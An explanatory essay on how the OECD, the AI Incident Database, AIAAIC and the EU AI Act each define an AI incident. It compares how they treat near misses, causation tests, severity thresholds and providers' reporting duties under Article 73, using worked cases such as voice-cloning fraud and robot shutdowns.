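# What counts as an AI incident: the definitions of the OECD, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and EU law

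## The four definitions and what each is for

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harming people, property, the environment or society. Governments, researchers and volunteers record such events, partly to learn from them and partly to hold somebody responsible, but they disagree about what counts as one. Four different definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member states; the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, two public collections of cases; and the European Union, in its 2024 AI Act.

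Suppose a caller uses a cloned voice to talk somebody into a bank transfer, and a bank employee steps in before the money leaves. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses this case as an example of what AIID accepts as an incident, provided that a source documents both the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (May 2024), the same event is only a hazard, because no harm followed. It is not a "serious incident" in EU law either, since that definition covers harm that has happened and excludes near misses, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. AIAAIC's definition covers events that "potentially" cause harm, so it could include this one, but only if it became public.

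Nobody need dispute the facts of such a case. The answers differ largely because each body needs the word for a different job.

### What each body needs the word for

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs AIID, which opened to the public in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains why it was created. Aviation and other mature industries keep a record of their failures, but the makers of intelligent systems had none, so companies kept making the same mistakes. The definition therefore has to cover anything a later designer could learn from. Designers may learn as much from a collision that a bystander narrowly prevented as from one that happened, which is a good reason to count both. The definition also includes the word "alleged" because AIID works from public sources and does not try to settle whether every claim in them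 is true.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to the *AIAAIC Repository* page in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become a public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. It is meant for a broad audience, and Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), a group of volunteers working with AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall, complained in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that existing lists of AI harms cater to practitioners and governments and neglect the wider public. The collection's concerns include job displacement, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The original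 focus on reputation seems to survive in AIAAIC's definition, which requires an incident to become public and take the form of a loss or a "crisis". An earlier wording, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) quote in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, did not mention harm.

The OECD wrote its definitions for governments to use. It wants countries to use the same terms so that they can learn from one another's cases, while each country decides how much of what the definitions cover to regulate. The OECD also bases a common reporting framework on the definitions, as well as its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers events automatically from news articles.

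The AI Act's definition has legal consequences. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident", and *Article 73* obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to notify a national authority when one occurs. The provider must do this as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of dangerous patterns and clear accountability for providers among the purposes of reporting. Providers of general-purpose AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have a parallel duty to notify the EU's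 AI Office. These duties do not create a public archive. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the notifications go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to pool or publish them.

### The wording

The table sets out the operative terms of each definition. The AIID terms come from Atherton and McGregor, and the OECD terms come from the OECD's own paper. The AIAAIC and EU terms follow the quotations in Sidhu and colleagues.

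| Body | Term | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | AI incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated" |
| AIAAIC | Incident | A "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and "causes or potentially causes harm" |
| OECD | AI incident | An "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm |
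| EU AI Act | Serious incident | An "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" with one of four results, direct or indirect: a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |

The OECD's four kinds of harm are:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group, psychological harm included;
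- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries takes in the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights (the OECD puts hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation here);
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation treated as harm to property.

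This definition is broad enough to cover events before anybody uses the system, because the OECD accepts that training a model on proprietary information may infringe copyright and so cause harm during development.

The OECD then classifies events by whether they led to harm and, if so, how severe the harm was. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the four harms, and an incident is one that has. A serious incident has led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. A fault that could have killed thousands but hurt nobody is therefore still a hazard (a "serious hazard", in the OECD's terms), while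 a fault that causes one minor injury is an incident.

The OECD meant its definition of a serious incident to align with the EU's, but the two differ. The EU's list does not include harm to communities. Its clause on fundamental rights also omits the word "serious", whereas the OECD requires a serious violation or a serious breach.

### Neighbouring terms

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. AIID calls this a near harm and counts it as an incident only if something outside the system, such as the bank employee, prevented the harm. The OECD classes near misses as *hazards*, a broader category that also includes circumstances where nothing has yet gone wrong, such as a weakness in a system's design or training.

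AIID's nearest equivalent to a hazard is the *issue*, an alleged harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. AIAAIC also has a second category besides incidents, the *controversy*. Confusingly, Abercrombie and colleagues call these entries issues too.

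In AIID, a *report* is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An *incident record* is the editors' account of one event, and they may attach many reports to it. A lawsuit over an already recorded collision therefore adds a report but no new incident record. In EU law, however, a report is the notification that a provider sends to an authority.

A *high-risk AI system* belongs to one of the classes that the AI Act regulates most strictly, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed what counts as a "safety component", one basis for classifying a system as high-risk, to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes. Because Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, such a change alters which events a company must report, even though the wording of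 Article 3(49) stays the same.

### How the OECD wrote its text

In November 2022 OECD staff gave the organisation's working party on AI a concept note with a preliminary definition. Agarwal and Nene quote a short OECD text, perhaps from about this stage, that covered only harm to persons, property or the environment, and infringement of human rights. An expert group was formally set up in January 2023. The OECD also compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments on risk and harm, and published the results that October as *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023). Most of these documents base their definitions on actual harm, potential harm or both. The OECD started from that distinction, using "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm.

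Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, who wrote the OECD's May 2024 paper, used the EU's draft definition of a serious incident as one of their models and reprinted it in an annex. The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident closely resembles the EU draft, but has a lower threshold for severity. It includes injuries short of death or serious harm, and disruptions that are reversible. An OECD committee approved the paper on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act.

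Some of the same people worked on more than one of the projects. Irina Orssich of the European Commission co-chaired the expert group with two American officials and a researcher from the Jozef Stefan Institute. Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor of AIID advised on the text, and Paeth did some of the initial research and drafting. Their employer, the Digital Safety Research Institute, announced that they had applied what they learned from building the database, and quoted McGregor welcoming "a consensus definition". In turn, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) acknowledged in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the OECD's discussions had greatly shaped their own definitions.

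AIID's contributors had helped to make the consensus text, so the differences do not come from ignorance. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) even announced that AIID would harmonise its issues with the OECD's hazards. The guide of October 2026 does this only in part. In it, Atherton and McGregor explain an issue as a hazard, vulnerability or concern "not yet tied to a qualifying event", but they keep the name "issue" and still count near harms as incidents. Keeping its own definitions is a defensible choice for a database whose purpose is to stop failures from recurring.

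### A rule set that grows, or a fixed text

AIID's test includes more than the sentence in the table. Its page *Defining an "AI Incident"* starts from aviation, where a cockpit fire that burns the crew is an accident and one that they quickly put out is an incident. "Incident" there means the lesser event, close to what the OECD would call a hazard. Aviation has clear definitions, but nobody has drawn equally clear lines between algorithms, intelligence and the harms they cause, so AIID uses "adaptive criteria", a growing set of rules in its editors' guide.

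In the current version, an editor checks whether each submission describes a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. For causation, the guide offers a but-for test of whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The rules are defaults, so editors may depart from them where applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence, and they note important departures.

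Some of this growth came from reports that were hard to classify. By 2022 AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. As McGregor and colleagues explain, the editors knew of no Palestinian whom the system had misidentified, so they had no clear event to record, but rejecting the reports would have lost evidence of a salient danger. The category of issue let them record such reports. McGregor and colleagues also introduced the *variant*, an incident that has the same system and causes as a known incident and does similar harm, because a single model can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way.

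The argument for working like this is that general definitions leave many details to whoever applies them, as Paeth and colleagues, who had contributed to intergovernmental definitions, found. Their best example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm ended, given that many children went into foster care. None of the four definitions in the table settles whether this is one incident or one for every family. An editor who meets the problem can write a rule for it that later editors can use.

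The advantage of a fixed text is that people can know in advance what they must do. A provider with 15 days to notify an authority cannot wait for an editor to think the case through. Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments must eventually reconcile their definitions because definitions determine obligations, whereas several schemes for classifying incidents can coexist without trouble. Agarwal and Nene want standard definitions to make comparison easier. They say that an AIAAIC entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions does not meet the OECD's definition. Criteria that expand over time also make comparison harder within a single database, because an entry from 2021 may have met different criteria from one made in 2026.

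In practice, a fixed definition needs further rules too. The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidance on the duty to report, and the OECD's paper adds a page of clarifications to its definition and leaves the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction. The definitions still differ in who can correct a mistake and when. AIID's editors can reclassify a record later, but a provider that wrongly decided it had no serious incident may have missed a legal deadline by the time the mistake is found.

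## Harm that happened, harm narrowly avoided and harm that might come

In AIID's Incident 8, self-driving Uber cars ran red lights. Paeth and colleagues give it as an example of a near harm, because only the circumstances around the cars kept them from hurting anyone. The OECD's experts considered almost the same event, an autonomous vehicle that fails to stop at a junction and harms nobody. It is a hazard under the definitions they settled on, and EU law does not treat it as a serious incident.

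### The OECD's missing middle step

The OECD's 2023 stocktaking describes an early scale with four steps: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. In a near miss, an AI system almost caused harm, and circumstance rather than safety measures prevented it. A self-driving car on sale with a known defect would be a hazard. If the car ran through a junction without hitting anybody, that would be a near miss, and a harmful collision would be an incident. The experts later counted near misses as hazards, because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident.

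This left a very mixed category. Besides near misses, the OECD's 2024 paper counts "AI-related risks" as hazards if they could lead to incidents. The stocktaking's examples of possible hazards include poor training data and a system that can draw inferences without human review. The category therefore covers both a car that has just run a red light and a dataset that might later produce a bad model. Since the change, somebody must still judge whether harm was plausible, but no longer has to judge how close it came.

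*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a framework for the OECD that covers hazards as well as incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. A country that adopted it could still record the red-light case, but as a hazard rather than an incident.

### What the EU took out

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have covered near misses. As the OECD's stocktaking records, the draft defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. By March 2024 the definition had only the words "leads to", so it no longer covered near misses.

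Other EU laws still cover harm that was narrowly avoided. The Medical Device Regulation includes events that might have led to a death or a serious deterioration in somebody's health. In EU aviation law, "serious incident" means an event whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, whereas the AI Act uses the term only for events that caused actual harm.

Any of four results meets the AI Act's requirement of harm, and one of them is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. As the Act is worded, that infringement is enough, without proof that it also caused an injury or a loss.

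### AIID's test

AIID's editors check each submission for five things: an event, an AI system, causation, harm and evidence. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide of October 2026, the event may be one occurrence or a traceable series, but not a general risk, a trend or a criticism. Editors don't need to know the exact model, as long as the source establishes that AI was involved. The harm or near harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. One source is enough if it supports the essential event and the editor can express any uncertainty without speculating.

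An event is a near harm only if the system helped to create a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm" and something independent of the system prevented that harm. If a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually is not a near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the injury. A failed cyberattack can also count if a real target was in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance saved it. The guide warns editors not to count every blocked probe.

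Whether an event counts as an incident often depends on whether anyone has used the AI's output. A false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error or an issue, but the same citation in a court filing is an incident. A deceptive image that researchers generate in a laboratory is usually an issue, and becomes part of an incident when someone circulates it to defraud investors. In a scam, the incident may begin when the fraudster contacts the target, before any money moves.

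The guide also has a list of presumptive exclusions:

- thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios;
- general criticism of a product or technology;
- benchmark failures, errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafting;
- security demonstrations that lead to no harm or credible near harm;
- routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience;
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the intended use of some data;
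- aggregate claims that do not describe a bounded episode and that editors cannot break down into identifiable events.

An editor may still accept such a source if it documents a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm.

### Where issues came from

In an early round of Google searches for the AI Incident Database (AIID), the collectors left out results that were hypothetical, academic or without real harm, according to the database's account of its history. But by November 2022 AIID accepted near harms, and it had more than 300 incidents, drawn from more than 2,000 reports. McGregor and colleagues explain that the review queue had also filled with reports that failed the criteria for incidents but still showed where AI could do harm.

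In their blog post, McGregor and colleagues called the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident "eventy". A news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China did not meet it because the harm, which they considered inevitable, had not happened yet. An article on the risks of deepfakes in online relationships did not meet it either, because the article gave no specific example. Their solution was to add issues as a second tier, and variants for repeated failures of the same system. They took the idea of two tiers partly from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system catalogues known weaknesses in software. A weakness in a web server is different from a leak of somebody's private data through it, and the people who run the server should not have to wait for a leak before fixing the weakness.

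They also made a legal argument for a tier that does not presume an incident. If governments start to punish companies for failing to disclose incidents, such a tier gives companies a reason to come forward early. An authority could waive penalties for those that disclose before the classification is settled.

AIID's definition of an "issue" covers harm that nobody has yet detected, as well as harm that has not happened. The current guide treats a study of a statistical disparity as an issue if it identifies no particular events. If researchers showed that a pricing algorithm had overcharged people in poor districts, but did not trace a single transaction, AIID would file this as an issue until somebody found the underlying cases. The OECD's definition of an incident is broader here because it includes a "circumstance" that leads to harm, so the overcharging could be an incident straight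 away. AIID's rule may have become stricter, since Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID did index harms spread across society as incidents, even where no individual's harm was visible.

### Controversies and secrecy

AIAAIC's definitions are loose and have changed; the earlier wording did not mention harm. The current definition of an incident uses the word "potentially" without a limit like AIID's external factor. Part of the current text probably comes from business continuity planning. The international standard for that field, ISO 22301, defines an incident as an event that can be, or could lead to, "a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis", and AIAAIC uses the same four nouns in the same order. The word "crisis" can cover cases where nobody has yet shown that a company's product hurt somebody.

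AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, does not clearly distinguish incidents from controversies. It defines neither term, refers people to a user guide for the criteria, and uses "the incident/controversy" throughout, so the person submitting a case never has to choose. It asks for "actual or potential" impacts. It also lists two kinds of case as of particular interest: those that result in demonstrable harm, and those in which people think the real or perceived opacity of a system or its governance contributed to a controversy or backlash.

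The second of these does not require harm, which makes sense given what AIAAIC campaigns for. According to an article in Influence (2021), a public relations magazine, AIAAIC believes that everyone should know when an AI or algorithmic system is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them, and should be able to understand how it works. If people have a right to know, a secret system is worth recording even before anyone can prove what it did to them. The databases' fields reflect the same difference of interest. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) lists a field for transparency issues in AIAAIC, and one for whether harm was "nearly missed" in the taxonomy used with AIID.

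Secrecy can also matter to the OECD, but only when it affects people's rights. The stocktaking gives the example of an employer who monitors staff with AI without telling them, which may violate their right to privacy.

The same concern with people's right to know helps to explain why AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. Somebody who loses a benefit payment has the same complaint whether the decision came from a trained model or a fixed formula. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the OECD's definition of an AI system, which requires a machine that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a simple formula may not qualify. Participants in OECD workshops warned that a strict definition could miss systems that do similar harm, such as "smart contracts", programs that make financial trades on their own without necessarily using recognised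 AI techniques.

### Five cases

In the cases below, nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The AIID answers come from Atherton and McGregor, except the one for the biased system. The other answers are based on the wording of each definition, and those for AIAAIC are the least certain.

| Case | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) | Possibly an incident, if it becomes public | Not a serious incident |
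| A robot detects its own fault and shuts itself down | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident | Possibly an incident, if it becomes a public disruption | Not a serious incident |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer on which nobody relies | Hazard, if such answers could plausibly do harm | Usually an issue or a product error | Possibly a controversy, if it draws criticism | Not a serious incident |
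| A paper demonstrates a vulnerability | Hazard, if an attack could plausibly do harm | Issue | Possibly a controversy | Not a serious incident |
| Critics expose a biased system and its owner withdraws it before use | Hazard | Issue | Probably a controversy | Not a serious incident |

AIID classifies the two robots differently, while the OECD can classify both as hazards. The OECD's earlier definition of a near miss would have distinguished between them, because it excluded harm that safety measures had prevented. In its 2024 paper, the OECD describes near misses only as events that "could have led to an AI incident".

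AIID would class the biased system as an issue rather than an incident, because AIID's rule for automated decisions requires that an identifiable person or group has been subjected to one. AIAAIC may consider the case worth recording because the system was exposed, especially if the owner had kept it secret. The OECD's classification could change if building the system had broken the law, for instance by infringing copyright.

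### Should near misses count?

The argument for counting near misses as incidents is that people can learn the same lessons from them as from accidents, without anyone being hurt. The usual model is aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. The database attributes much of the industry's safety to its shared archive of accidents and lesser incidents. Participants in the OECD's workshops also agreed that a definition should be able to capture events in which AI "nearly caused" harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident.

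Aviation's record is weaker evidence for AIID's approach than it looks. Deaths also fell because of decades of better safety systems and training, so the decline does not show how much near-miss reports contributed. Pilots, flight attendants and mechanics also send confidential reports of near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which held more than a million reports when Turri and Dzombak wrote. AIID depends on public sources, which may never cover a near miss that embarrasses a company and injures nobody. Turri and Dzombak suggest that AI databases should accept anonymous reports from developers and users. Without something similar, AIID may still record very few near harms, even with a sensible rule for including them.

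The main argument against a class for narrowly avoided harm, and the one that persuaded the OECD's experts, is that it has no clear boundary. Almost any malfunction could have hurt somebody if enough else had gone wrong. AIID in effect responds by asking what prevented the harm as well as how close it came. An editor can often tell from a news report that a bank employee stopped a transfer, which is easier than estimating how likely the transfer was.

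This test helps, but editors must still judge closeness to some extent, because the harm must be one that could "readily" have followed. The OECD's experts had a similar test, which separated harm avoided by circumstance from harm avoided by safety measures, and they dropped the category anyway. Under AIID's guide, an AI system may include its human operators, which makes it harder to decide what is external. A passer-by who cuts the power to a robot is clearly external, but a safety driver whose job is to brake when an automated car makes a mistake may not be. If the driver is part of the system, the braking is a built-in safeguard and the event is not a near harm; otherwise, every routine correction might be one.

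The rule also leaves out cases that would help people learn from faults. If two robots have the same defect but only one has an automatic stop, only the one without it produces an incident. There is a practical reason for this, since a database that recorded every successful safeguard would fill up with systems working as intended, but an engineer studying the defect would want to know about both robots.

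The OECD's alternative also has a vague boundary, because "could plausibly lead to" harm is no more precise than "could readily have produced" it. But its category of incidents is cleaner, since all of them involve harm. That matters more to a regulator than to AIID, whose editors can reclassify doubtful cases. A legal duty can still have a vague boundary, as the Medical Device Regulation shows. In practice, mandatory reporting may be a bigger problem. Participants in the OECD's workshops thought it could discourage companies from reporting on themselves and so capture near misses less well. If they are right, restoring "might have led" to the AI Act would not by itself reveal many near misses, and a confidential, voluntary channel like aviation's would probably reveal more.

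## How far AI must be the cause, and how bad the harm must be

AIID and the European Commission both use a but-for test for causation. In Atherton and McGregor's version for AIID, a system's omissions and delegated authority count as well as its actions and outputs. The AI must have played an important part, but it need not be the main cause. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or more probably would not, have occurred without it.

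In these but-for tests, an AIID editor asks whether the event would have happened without the AI system, while a provider that follows the Commission's draft asks whether it would have happened if the system had been working properly.

### When the system works as designed

The difference comes from the word "incident", which the AI Act leaves undefined. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and draws no strict line between incidents and malfunctions. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These faults count as incidents even if they hurt nobody, and become serious incidents when harm follows. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only once harm has followed, and treats a malfunction as one possible cause, alongside the development and use of AI.

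Suppose a fraudster clones a manager's voice with a commercial tool that works as designed, and persuades an employee to transfer €200,000. AIID counts this as an incident because its guide includes deliberate misuse of tools that work properly. The OECD does too, because it treats intentional misuse as a form of use and financial loss as harm to property. AIAAIC could record the loss once it became public. On the Commission's reading, however, the fraud is hard to classify as an incident, because the tool did not deviate from its design.

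That might change if the provider promised in the technical documentation that the tool would refuse to imitate real people. The draft also treats a failure to deliver the documented performance as a malfunction, even under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oddly, this means a provider may have something to report if its promised safeguard fails, but not if it never promised one. A voice-cloning tool is unlikely to be a high-risk system, but the same problem arises with systems that are. For example, a hiring system that an employer deliberately sets to screen out older applicants may be working exactly as documented.

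The definitions treat an outage in almost the opposite way. If a chatbot is offline for an afternoon, that would be an incident under the Commission's draft, though the Act only requires serious incidents to be reported. AIID excludes routine downtime unless someone documents a consequential harm, and annoyance is not enough, even for thousands of users. The OECD would classify the outage as a hazard at most. Unlike the OECD and the EU, AIAAIC doesn't limit "disruption" to critical infrastructure, so a widely reported outage might qualify there if it could have caused harm. If the outage delays a hospital's diagnosis and a patient dies, the event meets all the definitions, though for AIAAIC it must also become public.

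Harm can count even when a person's action comes between it and the AI. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. However, the draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use, or from unexpected mistakes by users. AIID has no such exclusion, but it requires the AI itself to have contributed. If a company gathers employee data for an AI project and ordinary access controls fail to protect the data, AIID considers the leak out of scope. The OECD's definition could cover that leak, because it includes harm that the development of AI indirectly leads to.

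As lawyers know, but-for tests also fail when something else would have caused the same harm. For example, a hiring system may reject a woman whom the company's equally biased recruiters would have rejected anyway. Applied strictly, AIID's test suggests that the system wasn't implicated, which seems wrong. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" may help if a rejection by a machine counts as a different concrete harm from a rejection by a recruiter, but the draft does not specify whether it does. The OECD avoids the problem by offering no test beyond "directly or indirectly leads to", so each user of the definition has to decide.

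### What the EU means by serious

Harm caused by a fault falls under Article 3(49) only if it is one of four kinds. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reported broad industry criticism that many of the terms are undefined or vague. In its draft, the Commission tries to set thresholds for them.

The threshold for harm to *health* is lower than "serious" might suggest. The Commission took most of its list from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness and hospitalisation, but also temporary impairment of a body function, so a broken wrist would probably count. A psychological disease is serious if it keeps somebody from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

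For *critical infrastructure*, the threshold is very high, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include:

- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure;
- the loss of patient data, civil registries or financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct;
- the permanent loss of a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace;
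- the destruction of a navigation or communications satellite.

A blackout that leaves a region without electricity for a day would be serious, but it does not meet this part of the definition if the operator restores the supply and nothing is permanently lost. The OECD would still count it as an ordinary AI incident. Any deaths during the blackout could make it a serious incident in EU law under the part of the definition that covers health.

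For *property*, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its intended purpose. The draft says that the amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss of value are not decisive, but "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Exceeding 5% is therefore required, but does not by itself make the damage serious. For a car that cost €30,000, the threshold is €1,500. A €2,000 scrape exceeds it, but the car still drives, so the damage is probably not serious.

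A percentage minimum treats cheap and expensive things differently. A destroyed €200 phone passes both tests, while €90,000 of damage to a €2 million machine falls below the minimum even if the machine no longer works. The draft lists other considerations that might correct such results, including people's livelihoods, cultural significance, permanence and effects on the surrounding area, and a footnote adds that seriousness should generally take account of the harm's scale, scope and monetary value. The draft does not rank these considerations. The tests are also hard to apply to stolen money, which has no purchase price and no usability to impair.

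For the *environment*, the Commission relies on existing EU directives, whose criteria include the condition of the place before the damage and how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is. The draft gives no numerical threshold for such damage.

### One refused loan

The remaining part of the definition, Article 3(49)(c), covers infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. Apart from death, it is the only harm listed without the word "serious", but the Commission reads it narrowly. Under its draft, infringements are reportable only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often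 misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

An earlier example in the same draft does not fit this reading. To illustrate indirect causation of the harms in Article 3(49), the Commission describes a credit-scoring system that incorrectly flags one person as unreliable, after which the lender refuses a loan. Nobody is injured, no infrastructure fails and no property is damaged, so only limb (c) could apply. But one refusal is not large-scale, and it may not infringe a fundamental-rights obligation if the error did not involve discrimination or the misuse of personal data.

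The drafters may have meant the loan example to illustrate only causation. But a provider may first learn of a discriminatory system from a single complaint like this one. It would then have to examine many other decisions to find out whether the problem was large-scale, and the draft sets no minimum number of people affected.

The Commission argues that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of notifications that need no action. The practical concern is sensible, but the reading of the text is weak, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, and the legislators wrote "serious" into the other limbs but not into limb (c). Article 73 also requires an authority notified under limb (c) to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and those bodies could have good reason to hear about a single grave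 case. Requiring the interference to be significant, but not large in scale, would filter out trivial breaches and stay closer to the Act.

The reading matters because some providers have to report only under limb (c). If an AI system is a medical device, or if its provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 limits notifications to breaches of fundamental rights. In the Commission's example from the energy sector, a system uses a proxy for household income to decide where to cut power, and so repeatedly cuts off poorer areas.

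### The OECD's "serious AI incident" beside the EU's

Although the OECD meant the two definitions to align, they differ in every part.

| Part | OECD: serious AI incident | EU: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to harm |
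| Health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or groups of people | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management **and** operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management **or** operation |
| Rights | A **serious** violation of human rights, or a **serious** breach of law protecting fundamental, **labour and intellectual property** rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights |
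| Other harm | Serious harm to property, **communities** or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The "and" in the infrastructure row comes from the EU draft that the OECD used as a model. The final Act has "or". The change probably makes little practical difference.

The first row matters more. The OECD chose "series of events" partly so that smaller incidents could add up to a serious one. Minor harms to a thousand people from the same system might therefore count as a serious incident for the OECD, whereas the EU's wording refers to "an incident". Because the OECD mentions communities, it can also count harm to democratic processes. The EU list has no obvious place for such harm unless the event also breaches fundamental rights or irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

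The references to labour and intellectual property add less than they seem to, because the EU's Charter protects intellectual property and fair working conditions. Some breaches of those rights may therefore already fall under limb (c).

Each definition covers some incidents that the other doesn't. A deepfake campaign that seriously harms a community may count as serious only under the OECD definition, while an isolated, limited breach of fundamental rights may count as serious only under the literal text of the Act. The Commission's large-scale requirement would remove most of the difference over fundamental rights, in effect by restoring the word "serious", which the OECD added and the legislators left out.

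### Who has to report in December 2026

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15, 10 or two days, depending on the harm. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, although under the Commission's draft the infringement must also be a serious incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is useful when nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible. A company that only uses the system, called a deployer, must inform the provider immediately, meaning within 24 hours under the draft. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

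The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main requirements for them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

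The duty probably binds almost nobody yet, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until the later dates. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The same regulation moved machinery onto the list of products, such as cars and aircraft, that are governed by their own sector's law. Article 73 does not apply to AI in these products, so a fatal collision involving a self-driving car does not trigger a notification under the AI Act, even though AIID and the OECD would both readily call it an AI incident. For machinery, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the sector's own rules, to apply by August 2028.

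There also seems to be no final guidance on Article 73. The AI Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. The 5% minimum and the large-scale requirement are therefore still proposals.

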